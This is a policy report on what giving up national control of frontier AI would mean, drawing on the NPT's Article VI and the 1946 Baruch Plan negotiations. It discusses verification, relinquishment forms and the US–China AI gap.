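# Giving up national control of frontier AI: what nuclear disarmament would correspond to

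## What nuclear disarmament asks of nuclear states, and what a leading AI state has to give up

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. *Risky Business*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), summarizes the treaty as an exchange in which states without nuclear weapons agree not to seek them and states that have them agree to pursue disarmament.

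Artificial intelligence (AI) has no comparable treaty. A rule that kept dangerous AI systems from spreading would correspond to the promise made by states without nuclear weapons. The nuclear states' promise to disarm is harder to carry over, because it is unclear what a country that builds the world's most capable AI would have to hand over, switch off or destroy to keep such a promise.

In this report, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A leading state is one whose companies or agencies build frontier AI. Relinquishment means any step by which a leading state gives up frontier AI it already has, or sole control of it. No state has taken or promised such a step, so the evidence consists of historical precedent, draft treaties, technical estimates and argument, which deserve different amounts of trust.

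### Article VI and the record under it

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state and may not receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. These members must also accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material in peaceful use stays in peaceful use. The original members among them had 180 days to open talks with the agency, and eighteen months from the start of talks to bring an agreement into force.

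The disarmament promise is a single sentence, Article VI, in which each party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures relating to ...". The parties also undertake to negotiate a treaty on general and complete disarmament, meaning the abolition of armaments of all kinds, "under strict and effective international control".

Article VI is less specific than the duties the NPT places on states without nuclear weapons. It sets no deadline for disarmament; the phrase "early date" applies to ending the arms race, without naming a year. It sets no ceiling on warheads and no yearly cut. It also provides for no inspections. The international control it mentions belongs to a future treaty that has not been concluded, and the NPT's own safeguards duty applies to the states without nuclear weapons. Every member has the duty to negotiate, so Ireland has the same duty as Russia,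 although Ireland has no weapons to dismantle.

The treaty's preamble comes closer to describing the end state. In it, the parties look forward to ending the manufacture of nuclear weapons, liquidating existing stockpiles, and removing the weapons and their delivery vehicles from "national arsenals". But the preamble sets out no steps for achieving these aims.

Analysts at Chatham House, the London policy institute, judged that without Article VI it would have been exceptionally difficult, perhaps impossible, to get enough non-nuclear states to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they called the article "very limited". They argued that the bargain survives because, for most countries most of the time, the further spread of nuclear weapons is a much bigger threat than the unfairness of letting five states keep theirs.

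Lawyers disagree about how much the sentence demands. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on the central part of that question, and the president's casting vote decided it. They were unanimous on disarmament, which the Assembly had not asked about. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), they read Article VI as more than a duty to act in a certain way. They found that it creates "an obligation to achieve a precise result", nuclear disarmament, through negotiation in good faith. States must therefore "bring to a conclusion" the talks as well as hold them. The opinion was advisory, meaning it gave the Assembly legal advice and did not settle a dispute between states.

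The Carnegie Endowment (2011) summarized a debate between two lawyers who drew opposite conclusions about Article VI. Daniel Joyner argued that it demands diligent and consistent negotiation on disarmament itself, and that the nuclear-weapon states were in breach because the talks held so far had been about arms control. Christopher Ford, a former US official, answered that the text obliges parties to pursue negotiations but prescribes no specific disarmament steps. Ford seems to be right about the steps, and the Court's stricter reading does little to help Joyner on that point, because it adds a required outcome but no date or intermediate stages. A government can accept that reading in full and maintain that it is still working toward disarmament. The Lieber Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Part II* quotes a January 2022 joint statement in which the five nuclear-weapon states declared that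 they remained committed to Article VI.

Their arsenals have nevertheless shrunk by more than four-fifths since the peak in the mid-1980s, and most of the reduction came from decisions in Washington and Moscow. The world had more than 70,000 warheads at the peak, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). In January 2026 it had about 12,187, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the latest yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

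Military stockpiles hold about 9,745 warheads for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The total number of warheads is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Over the year, the American store of retired warheads fell from 1,477 to 1,342 and the Russian store from 1,150 to 1,020 (SIPRI 2026, country table). Kristensen and Korda expect that new warheads may soon enter stockpiles faster than retired ones are dismantled. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

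States without nuclear weapons have pushed for disarmament themselves. A 2016 General Assembly resolution led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in January 2021 (Peace and Health Blog, *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations. In May 2026 the NPT's review conference became the third in a row to close without an agreed final document (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Negotiators had removed all language on AI from the draft (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, 2026).

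An AI treaty that copied Article VI would copy its gaps too, and the leading states could honour the text for fifty years while keeping most of what they have. But Article VI also lists the end of the arms race separately from disarmament, and that distinction is worth copying. In AI, ending the race would correspond to an agreement to stop building more capable systems, under which a leading state would give up future gains but keep everything it already has. Disarmament corresponds to relinquishing existing holdings, and defining that requires knowing what a leading state's holdings are.

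### The parts of a frontier AI programme

A modern AI model is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. How it behaves depends on a very long list of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model.

Training is the process that sets the weights. A computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. The examples come first from text and other material gathered in bulk, and later from tasks on which the model receives a reward for success. Inference is running the finished model, which does not change the weights. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

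Developers measure the scale of training in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Draft agreements on AI count hardware in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100.

Drafters limit how many chips one owner may connect because, in practice, this limits what that owner can train, at least until training methods improve. If a training run takes 10^26 FLOP and the chips average a third of their top speed, 100,000 H100s would finish it in about five weeks, while 1,000 would need about nine and a half years.

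Methods improve over time, including the design of the model, the training recipe and the software that keeps thousands of chips working together. This algorithmic progress makes it possible to reach the same capability with less computation. If it cut the computation needed in the example to a third, the owner of a thousand chips would finish in a little over three years.

Training data is another ingredient. Much of it is public text, and some comes from paid experts or from other models. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, judge that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly did this with Western models. The remaining ingredient is people, whose skill is partly tacit, meaning that they learned it by practice and no document fully captures it.

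A nuclear arsenal has parts too, and they line up with these only roughly.

| Nuclear arsenal | Frontier AI programme | Where the match holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | Model weights | Both are the finished product; without it the capability is gone until someone rebuilds it | Anyone with access can copy a file, and inspectors cannot count copies; the same weights serve customers and armies |
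| Fissile material (highly enriched uranium, plutonium) | AI chips | Both are scarce physical inputs with few suppliers, and inspectors can count them | Chips have many civilian uses, and better methods reduce the number that a developer needs |
| Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Data centres and chip factories | Both are large, expensive sites and hard to hide | Data centres are ordinary businesses, and many chip factories stand outside the leading states |
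| Design knowledge and weapons scientists | Methods, researchers and engineers | Both survive the destruction of everything else | AI staff work for private firms and change employers; methods improve from month to month |
| No close counterpart | Training data | | Much of it is public, and a strong model's answers can train a weaker one |

The physical rows match best, and they are also where nuclear verification has succeeded. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. Inspectors could not tell the two apart from the outside, so they measured neutron emissions, which differed because the missiles carried different warhead loads. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent yet, because no instrument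 can measure what harm a model could do, and research on the inner workings of models has not produced evidence that experts generally accept.

That is a fair account of the weights row, but it applies much less to chips. Counting chips in a building is more like counting missiles than like interpreting a model's internals, and an inspector who knows the number of chips knows roughly how large a training run the site can support. How much an agreement can verify therefore depends a good deal on which row it covers.

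Ownership is another difference, and it affects every row of the table. The five nuclear-weapon states own their warheads. In a leading AI state, frontier AI mostly belongs to companies under the state's laws, so the state must take control of the weights, or compel the owners, before it can give anything up. Governments can do this quickly when they want to. Dodge and Hochberg describe how, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department wrote to the AI company Anthropic demanding that it treat its newest models as export-controlled, and Anthropic withdrew them from public release. The withdrawal was temporary, and the weights never left the company.

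### Four forms of relinquishment

A leading state can hand the parts in the table to someone else, keep less of them, destroy them, or share the knowledge behind them.

Internationalization means handing over frontier work from national control to a body that several states run. The usual proposal is a joint project, an AI development effort that several governments own and oversee. Chips, weights and staff would all move to the new body, or at least come under its control. The idea goes back to early nuclear diplomacy. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons from "national armaments", as the International Court of Justice recalled in its 1996 opinion, and the NPT's preamble similarly refers to "national arsenals". The word "national" leaves room for an arsenal or a laboratory that belongs to no single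 nation, which is roughly what the American Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed for atomic energy. After internationalization the capability still exists, but the leading state can no longer decide alone what happens to it.

In a rollback, a state gives up some of its AI capability by returning to systems less capable than those it already has, much as the United States and Russia reduced their nuclear arsenals. It keeps its AI industry, chips and experts, and how much it gives up depends on how far back it goes.

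Destroying the weights corresponds to dismantling warheads. It is the easiest of the four to overrate because it looks the most complete, but a state that deletes a model and keeps the chips, methods, data and staff can train another. The useful measure is breakout time, the time a state needs to get a forbidden capability once it decides to break or leave an agreement. For dismantled warheads, breakout time depends on how much fissile material the state kept. For deleted weights, it depends mainly on chips and on how good the state's methods have become since, so it can shrink even when the state builds nothing.

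Knowledge is the hardest part to give up, because a state that shares an idea still has it. A leading state could instead give up its lead in knowledge by passing its methods to an international body or publishing them. Publication would end its monopoly, but this is an odd kind of disarmament, because the leader loses no capability and everyone else gains some. Nuclear-weapon states may not share weapons knowledge in this way, because Article I of the NPT bars them from helping any non-nuclear-weapon state to make a bomb.

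AI companies, by contrast, routinely publish weights. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and large American and Chinese firms built the model into their products within days to weeks, according to Dodge and Hochberg. A publisher cannot take back released weights. Publication works against the goal of making frontier AI scarcer, but someone who worries mainly about one state's monopoly may see it as the easiest remedy.

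### The objection that AI is not a weapon

The main objection to the nuclear comparison is that AI is a general-purpose commercial technology, so a state that gave it up would lose far more than a state that gave up a weapon. Dismantling a warhead doesn't shrink any civilian industry.

Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that a treaty can count and cap. In their view it is a general capability, and states compete over its inputs, by which they mean computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. One model can write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help to design a protein on the same day, with "no inspectable change in inventory". (By the article's own footnote, the ideas in this part came out of one author's conversation with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and a specialist writing agent produced the text, which the authors then edited.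 It is hard to think of a warhead that could have done the same for its owners.)

Arms control specialists who are far friendlier to restraint accept much of this. Shaw and colleagues, three scholars at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, write that AI fits poorly with treaties on capabilities that states can define, limit and monitor, because its most important effects may show up in the systems it changes and not in objects that anyone can count. They draw on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that restraint is harder when outsiders struggle to tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when it is deeply integrated into both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Nuclear weapons do fairly well on both counts, since a warhead is easy to tell from a power station and the civilian economy does not depend on warheads. AI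 does badly on both. Shaw and colleagues conclude that restraint should come early, before military and commercial users have built the technology into everything, whereas Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should deny the inputs to its rivals and race ahead.

Fujimoto and Benz add three differences from an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Governments built the bomb, while private companies are driving AI. Nuclear weapons are physical and need large infrastructure, while AI is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. And AI changes so fast that a treaty may be out of date by the time negotiators finish it. Speed is a serious problem for any treaty text, but the reference to small laboratories describes the frontier poorly in 2026. OpenAI and its partners announced a $500 billion infrastructure programme called Stargate in January 2025.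 Actual spending has lagged well behind, but companies would be unlikely to plan on that scale for work that fits in a small laboratory.

In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* (*Stanford Social Innovation Review*, July 2024), Lilian Coral calls nuclear weapons a counterproductive analogy for AI. The heads of leading AI companies had compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risk of nuclear war, and Coral argues that this made headlines without steering the world's approach to AI in a helpful direction. Coral prefers the model of the international effort that sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, arguing that it shows how to channel a revolutionary technology for public benefit.

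The genome project was a publicly funded collaboration among several countries that put its data in the public domain. A leading state that followed that model would share control and publish results, which are two of the four forms of relinquishment above, but it would not reduce the capability. Coral's objection is therefore much stronger against rollback and deletion than against a joint project, and it depends on AI being mostly a source of benefits that more people should share. Someone who thinks the most capable systems are dangerous in anyone's hands will not be reassured by the genome precedent, because a published DNA sequence cannot carry out a cyberattack and a capable AI system could.

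The reply to the objection about cost is that states would have to give up only frontier AI. The NPT set a similar limit on a technology with both military and civilian uses. Article IV protects every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the safeguards in Article III exist so that reactors can run without feeding a weapons programme. Likewise, hospitals, schools and software companies would keep the AI they have, and restrictions would fall on a handful of developers. Anthropic described a similar limit when it discussed a pause. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as saying that a meaningful slowdown would need the agreement of "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries".

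How good this reply is depends on whether anyone can draw the line, and on what lies above it.

The line between what a state must give up and what it may keep is harder to draw for AI than for nuclear material. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while bomb makers want about 90 per cent, so a rule can set a limit between the two. No similar gap separates frontier models from ordinary ones. "Frontier" is also a relative term. If every leading state gave up its best models, the next best would become the frontier, so a treaty needs a fixed threshold.

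In *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, Li, Zhu and Lyu propose that regulators look at weights and training history more than at hardware. They would assign each system to a legal tier using the score R = α·log10(C) + β·D + γ·A, where C is the scale of computation, D the sensitivity of the data and A the system's degree of autonomy. Each tenfold increase in computation adds α to the score. C doesn't account for how efficiently developers use computation, so a developer with better methods can build an equally capable system with less of it and get a lower score. Any FLOP threshold has this weakness, so its administrators would have to keep lowering it as methods improve.

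AI capability above the line has both commercial and strategic value, and the objection about cost is weaker for the commercial part than it first appears. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe DeepSeek's R1 as good enough for many tasks compared with the best American systems, and radically cheaper. If that is right, much of the everyday value of AI is available some way below the frontier, and a state could stay there without wrecking its economy. Nvidia did lose about $589 billion of market value in one day after R1's release, so a lot of money depends on American firms and their suppliers staying ahead. But investors were reacting to a cheaper competitor, and their reaction is weak evidence of what a negotiated limit on both sides would cost.

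The reply greatly reduces the economic cost of relinquishment, but it does little to reduce the strategic loss. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Reviewers had examined roughly 198 of them by hand, but even a fraction of the rest would be extremely useful to an intelligence agency. Such a capability is valuable largely because rivals lack it, and it loses much of its value a year later, when they have it too. Frontier AI is therefore somewhat like a weapon, and a leading state would find its most weapon-like capabilities the hardest to give up.

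### Who leads in December 2026

The United States and China are the states that would have to make these choices. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says American and Chinese companies are "far and away" ahead of everyone else in frontier AI. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models are some months behind, and their developers often publish the weights. Dodge and Hochberg think China is also behind in the hardware needed to run advanced models.

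Such a gap gives Washington and Beijing reason to prefer different forms of relinquishment, whether or not they trust each other. The American lead would survive if both countries stopped where they are and kept their word, but it would vanish if both rolled back to a common ceiling below the Chinese level. A joint project would spread the lead among its members. Dodge and Hochberg think that China favours AI arms control because it expects to cheat while the Americans comply, and also because slowing the leader suits the follower, a motive it would have even if it were honest.

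Nuclear negotiators rarely had to deal with such a gap. In January 2026 the United States had about 5,042 warheads and Russia about 5,420, and this rough equality makes equal cuts easy to define, though not easy to agree on. A closer parallel to AI is 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb and it offered, on conditions, to give up its monopoly while the Soviet Union was working hard to get a bomb of its own.

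## The Baruch Plan of 1946

In December 1945 the foreign ministers of the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed in Moscow to create a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly set it up the following month. The United States had no detailed proposal to bring to it, so in January 1946 James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a position. Acheson's committee passed the job to five consultants, who had about seven weeks. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and the other three were executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric.

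### An authority that would own the dangerous work

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the idea most people had at the time, which was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to check that nobody was making one. Historians usually call the text the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

Most of the steps that lead to a power reactor also lead to a bomb, so a country could go a long way towards a weapon without breaking any rule, and the inspectors would have to judge its intentions. They would also lag behind the countries they inspected, because they could not look for a method they had never heard of. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single uranium enrichment plant, who would have to keep track of people as well as instruments. They doubted that good scientists would want a job of auditing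 and looking for bad faith. A government that feared its neighbour was cheating would also have a strong reason to start a secret programme itself.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous work out of national hands. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own the mines, the refineries and the plants that made bomb material. It would run its own reactors and do its own research, including research on explosives, so that nobody could get ahead of it. States and companies could do the safe work, such as running small research reactors, under its licence. This would make inspection much easier. If only the Authority could enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

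The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium is useful only to someone who already has uranium, so controlling uranium meant controlling the way to a bomb. The consultants also relied on denaturing, which meant mixing reactor fuel with another form of the same element to make it unusable in bombs but still good for power. They admitted that a state could undo this with a large enough effort. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years 1944 to 1951, call the reliance on denaturing misguided and say the mistake was plausibly foreseeable. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project to build the bomb during the war, and several scientists criticized the reliance on denaturing within weeks.

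The consultants also wanted the Authority's plants spread across several countries, so that no single state would hold all of them if the UN collapsed. They made it a condition that the United States should still be fairly secure, compared with any other country, if the arrangement failed.

The handover would come in stages, beginning with raw materials, going on to industrial plants and ending with explosives. Knowledge would also be shared in stages, with the design of the bomb last. Oppenheimer and the others treated knowledge as one element of the American monopoly and accepted that passing on any of it could speed up a rival. Acheson's committee estimated in its covering letter that what the United States had to reveal just to make the proposal understandable might save a capable country a year out of five. The committee said the United States would have to stop making bombs at some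 stage but declined to say when. The plan also did not specify whether the existing bombs would be destroyed or passed to the UN. Zaidi and Dafoe think this vagueness was probably deliberate, since each option had supporters in Washington.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and revised their plan with the help of friends who knew little about atomic matters. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) is the text of his speech to the commission on 14 June.

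Baruch kept the Authority but narrowed its role. As Zaidi and Dafoe read the plan, private industry would go on mining and refining under the Authority's inspection, and the Authority would own or manage only activities that threatened world security.

The consultants had said little about punishment, but Baruch made it the centre of his plan. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, any of the Security Council's five permanent members, including the Soviet Union, could veto penalties, even against itself. Baruch proposed that no state should be able to use a veto to escape punishment for breaking its agreements on atomic energy.

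His reason was breakout time, though he did not use the term. He told the commission that another country might need several years to make a bomb from scratch. Once the Authority had built plants around the world and the basic information was out, a state that seized a plant might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Any transfer to an international body has this problem, because spreading the plants protects members against one state inheriting everything but also puts bomb-making equipment within reach of states that had none.

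Baruch also said that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its full know-how only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Before a country gave up its "winning weapons", he said, "it must have more than words to reassure it". One of the Authority's earliest tasks would be a complete survey of the world's uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would have to open its territory near the beginning, well before the United States gave up its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because Washington could learn what it wanted to know in the early stages and then withdraw having given up very little.

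### Gromyko's reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June with a plan that reversed the Baruch Plan's order. States would first agree never to make or use atomic weapons, and within three months of the treaty taking effect they would destroy all existing ones, which only the United States had at the time. Each state would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council, where the veto would remain, would organize the exchange of scientific information and monitor compliance.

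| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the dangerous work | The Authority, from the mine onwards | The Authority, with private firms mining under inspection | Each state, under a ban on weapons |
| When the American bombs go | In the last stage, with no date | After control and penalties are working | Within three months |
| Who punishes a violator | Left open | The treaty's members, by penalties set in advance | National courts, and later in the talks also the Security Council |
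| Security Council veto | Left open | None for violators | Stays |

Gromyko gave some ground on punishment within weeks. *Atomic Energy Control*, an N.Z. Press Association dispatch of 31 July, reports that he told a closed committee meeting that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators. He also complained that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, which he said could never guarantee peace. The American consultants had also decided that inspection was not enough, but they concluded that an international body had to own the plants, while Gromyko concluded that states had to trust one another.

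### From the autumn of 1946 to the deadlock

By October the Soviet refusal to discuss control was becoming an embarrassment. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an essay by the historian David Holloway, draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to Moscow that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification in principle. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov told the General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly, but in November he proposed adding permanent international control and special inspection bodies to the Soviet position, and Stalin approved.

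So on paper the two sides were closer at the end of 1946 than in June. But Holloway thinks the cables show careful attention to how the Soviet position looked, not that Stalin wanted an agreement or thought one was possible.

Baruch pressed for a vote. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the commission adopted its first report, which included Baruch's terms, on 30 December. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and Gromyko repeated his objection to dropping the veto. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and this effectively ended the plan. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, calls it a dead letter by early 1947.

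The talks went on for more than a year after that. In June 1948 the Security Council considered an American proposal, supported by most of the commission, to suspend the commission's work. According to United Nations records, the Ukrainian delegate, Dmitry Manuilsky, warned that suspension would wreck the Assembly's resolutions on removing atomic weapons from national armaments, and the Soviet delegate reminded the Council that the Assembly had asked for a ban as well as control. Later in 1948 the Soviet side suggested concluding the ban and the control agreement at the same time. This narrowed the disagreement over which should come first, but by then few people on either side expected the talks to succeed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

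### Why it failed

The explanation that the texts support most directly is the order of steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made this point publicly in September 1946. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of how far its scientists had got and of how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States had a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. In Wallace's account, Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to show both cards first, after which Washington would decide whether to continue the game.

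Gromyko's proposed sequence had the opposite fault, but the Americans would have given up less hardware than they supposed. At the end of 1946 the United States had about seven bombs, by Zaidi and Dafoe's account. The government kept the figure so secret that one war plan of January 1946 called for 196, and Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the real number in 1947. Destroying the bombs would have left the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford intact, along with the people who knew how to run them. The main problem was that, after destroying its bombs, the United States would have had no good way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

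A state with factories can replace a weapon it has destroyed, but it cannot take back information it has disclosed. This makes Wallace's criticism stronger than Baruch's defenders admitted, and the same problem arises in every proposal to trade inspection for disarmament.

The veto got more attention than any other part of the plan and probably deserved less. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought Baruch was wrong to fight over it. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they liked, including by war, and a UN vote would neither stop nor help them. But Baruch had promoted his position on the veto so strongly at home that he could hardly give it up. The critics' argument, however, covers only punishment for a major breach. The Authority would also have had to decide every year where to build plants and whom to license,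 and the Soviet Union could expect to lose those votes. Skobel'tsyn wrote in 1946 that any such organization would in reality probably be American. On that reading, Moscow's insistence on a veto was a reasonable response to being outnumbered.

The Soviet Union used its fear of inspection partly as a pretext, but the fear was also real. A survey of its uranium mines and laboratories would have shown an attacker where to strike. Several American generals and public intellectuals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had the bomb, and even Bertrand Russell, a pacifist for much of his life, argued for threatening war. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without looking to Stalin like a threat to his survival. They draw on a later theory of arms control by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in which the openness needed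 to catch cheating exposes the honest party to attack. Of the obstacles they describe, this is the one that better diplomacy would have done least to remove.

The details of the Baruch Plan may not have mattered, because Stalin was already building his own bomb. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and most historians think he was unlikely to accept any form of international control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Gromyko was not a neutral witness, but his statement goes against the position he defended in 1946, and it fits what Stalin did.

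American commitment to an agreement was also weak. In Zaidi and Dafoe's judgement, the administration had given up on reaching one by the middle of 1946 and was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to a compromise because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. That expectation came largely from Groves, who usually told people the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. It took about four years from when he began making that estimate. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the senior scientists on Acheson's committee, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Oppenheimer later called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" (quoted in Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*, an article for the Los Alamos laboratory).

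Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. That seems right. Stalin would have refused the plan whatever the order of its steps, so its failure cannot show whether a fairer order would have worked between two governments that both wanted an agreement.

### How a radical scheme won support and lost it

Less than a year after Hiroshima, the only state with the bomb had made it official policy to hand atomic energy over to an international body with powers no other organization had. Zaidi and Dafoe find this amazing. The first of their nine lessons is that ideas that would normally look naive can become government policy when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics has recently failed.

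They trace the support to several conditions that happened to coincide. People had just lived through a war that destroyed cities, and they expected the next major war to do the same. Governments were already building new institutions, so one more did not seem strange. The atomic scientists had enormous prestige and campaigned hard. The Acheson-Lilienthal group brought together the State Department, liberal New Dealers and the scientists' movement. Byrnes's earlier attempt, in late 1945, had failed partly because he left out powerful sceptics in Congress.

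Some of the converts kept their old views about power. Byrnes came to support a cooperative plan when he found that the bomb was not helping him negotiate with the Soviets. Others hoped for popularity, or wanted to be able to blame Moscow when the talks broke down. Zaidi and Dafoe call these people realists. They say the realists' support was crucial because they held high office, but fickle because they only weakly preferred the policy.

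American support for international control was fragile. News of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946, and the same month George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent a long telegram arguing against cooperation. Soviet pressure on Iran and Turkey weakened support further. Public opinion could easily shift, since in September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90 per cent thought it would not stay secret for long. By the middle of 1947 even Oppenheimer was asking the new American delegate to pull out of the talks.

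Groves could dismiss anyone who doubted his estimate that the monopoly would last twenty years, because he had access to information they lacked and secrecy rules kept Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard from answering him properly. Policy on giving up the monopoly therefore rested on a wrong estimate. A domestic fight over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy also left the scientists less time for the international plan.

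Zaidi and Dafoe admit that their study relies mostly on other historians' work, has much more information about Washington than Moscow, and covers a single episode whose outcome one large shock could have changed. They advise readers to give more weight to the mechanisms than to the outcome. They list only a few things that might have changed the outcome, all drastic, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough equality in both atomic and conventional forces, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.

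### What carries over to AI

An agreement looks more equal in 2026 than it did in 1946, because the United States and China both have frontier AI or something a few months behind it. Both would give up capability from the start, and neither would have to forgo a technology it had never had. But the parties are harder to bring into negotiations. In 1946 one government owned the technology outright, while several companies in two countries now develop frontier AI. Zaidi and Dafoe expected in 2021 that private firms would push AI forward whatever governments did.

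The argument against relying on inspection applies well to AI. An inspector who knows less than the developers would miss the same sort of thing that worried the consultants. Their 1946 remedy, an authority that would do frontier research itself, was a precursor of the proposals for a single joint laboratory. Wallace's point about cards also applies. The state that is behind has an interest in hiding how far behind it is and how many chips it has, and an agreement that begins with a census of chips would require it to disclose that information first. Recent draft agreements, including *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also use stages.

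Advanced chips are only partly comparable to uranium as a physical bottleneck. The consultants were right that a bomb needs uranium, but the plan for owning the mines assumed that good ore was rare. By the 1950s prospectors had found so much more of it that, in Summerscales's account, controlling the mines was no longer workable. An Authority set up in 1947 might therefore have lost its main means of control within ten years. Advanced chips are easier to track than ore, but limiting them is a less reliable way to limit the danger, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. A state could also hand over its weights and keep a copy, whereas Gromyko's three-month deadline applied to objects that could be in only one place.

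AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe list this among the differences, and they describe the risks of AI as harder to see, more subtle and dependent on theory. If fear of a demonstrated weapon was a main reason people took the 1946 plan seriously, a similar offer today would have to win support on forecasts. They add that a nuclear arsenal stops gaining much value once it can survive a first strike, while nobody can see a point at which more AI stops being useful. A leader might accept parity in warheads above that level, but it is much less clear that one would accept parity in AI.

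Misjudging how long a lead will last is perhaps the mistake from 1946 that carries over most directly to AI. In both cases, the people who know most about the size of the lead are those who hold it. They have reason to overstate how long it will last when asked to share it, and to understate this when they want money to stay ahead.

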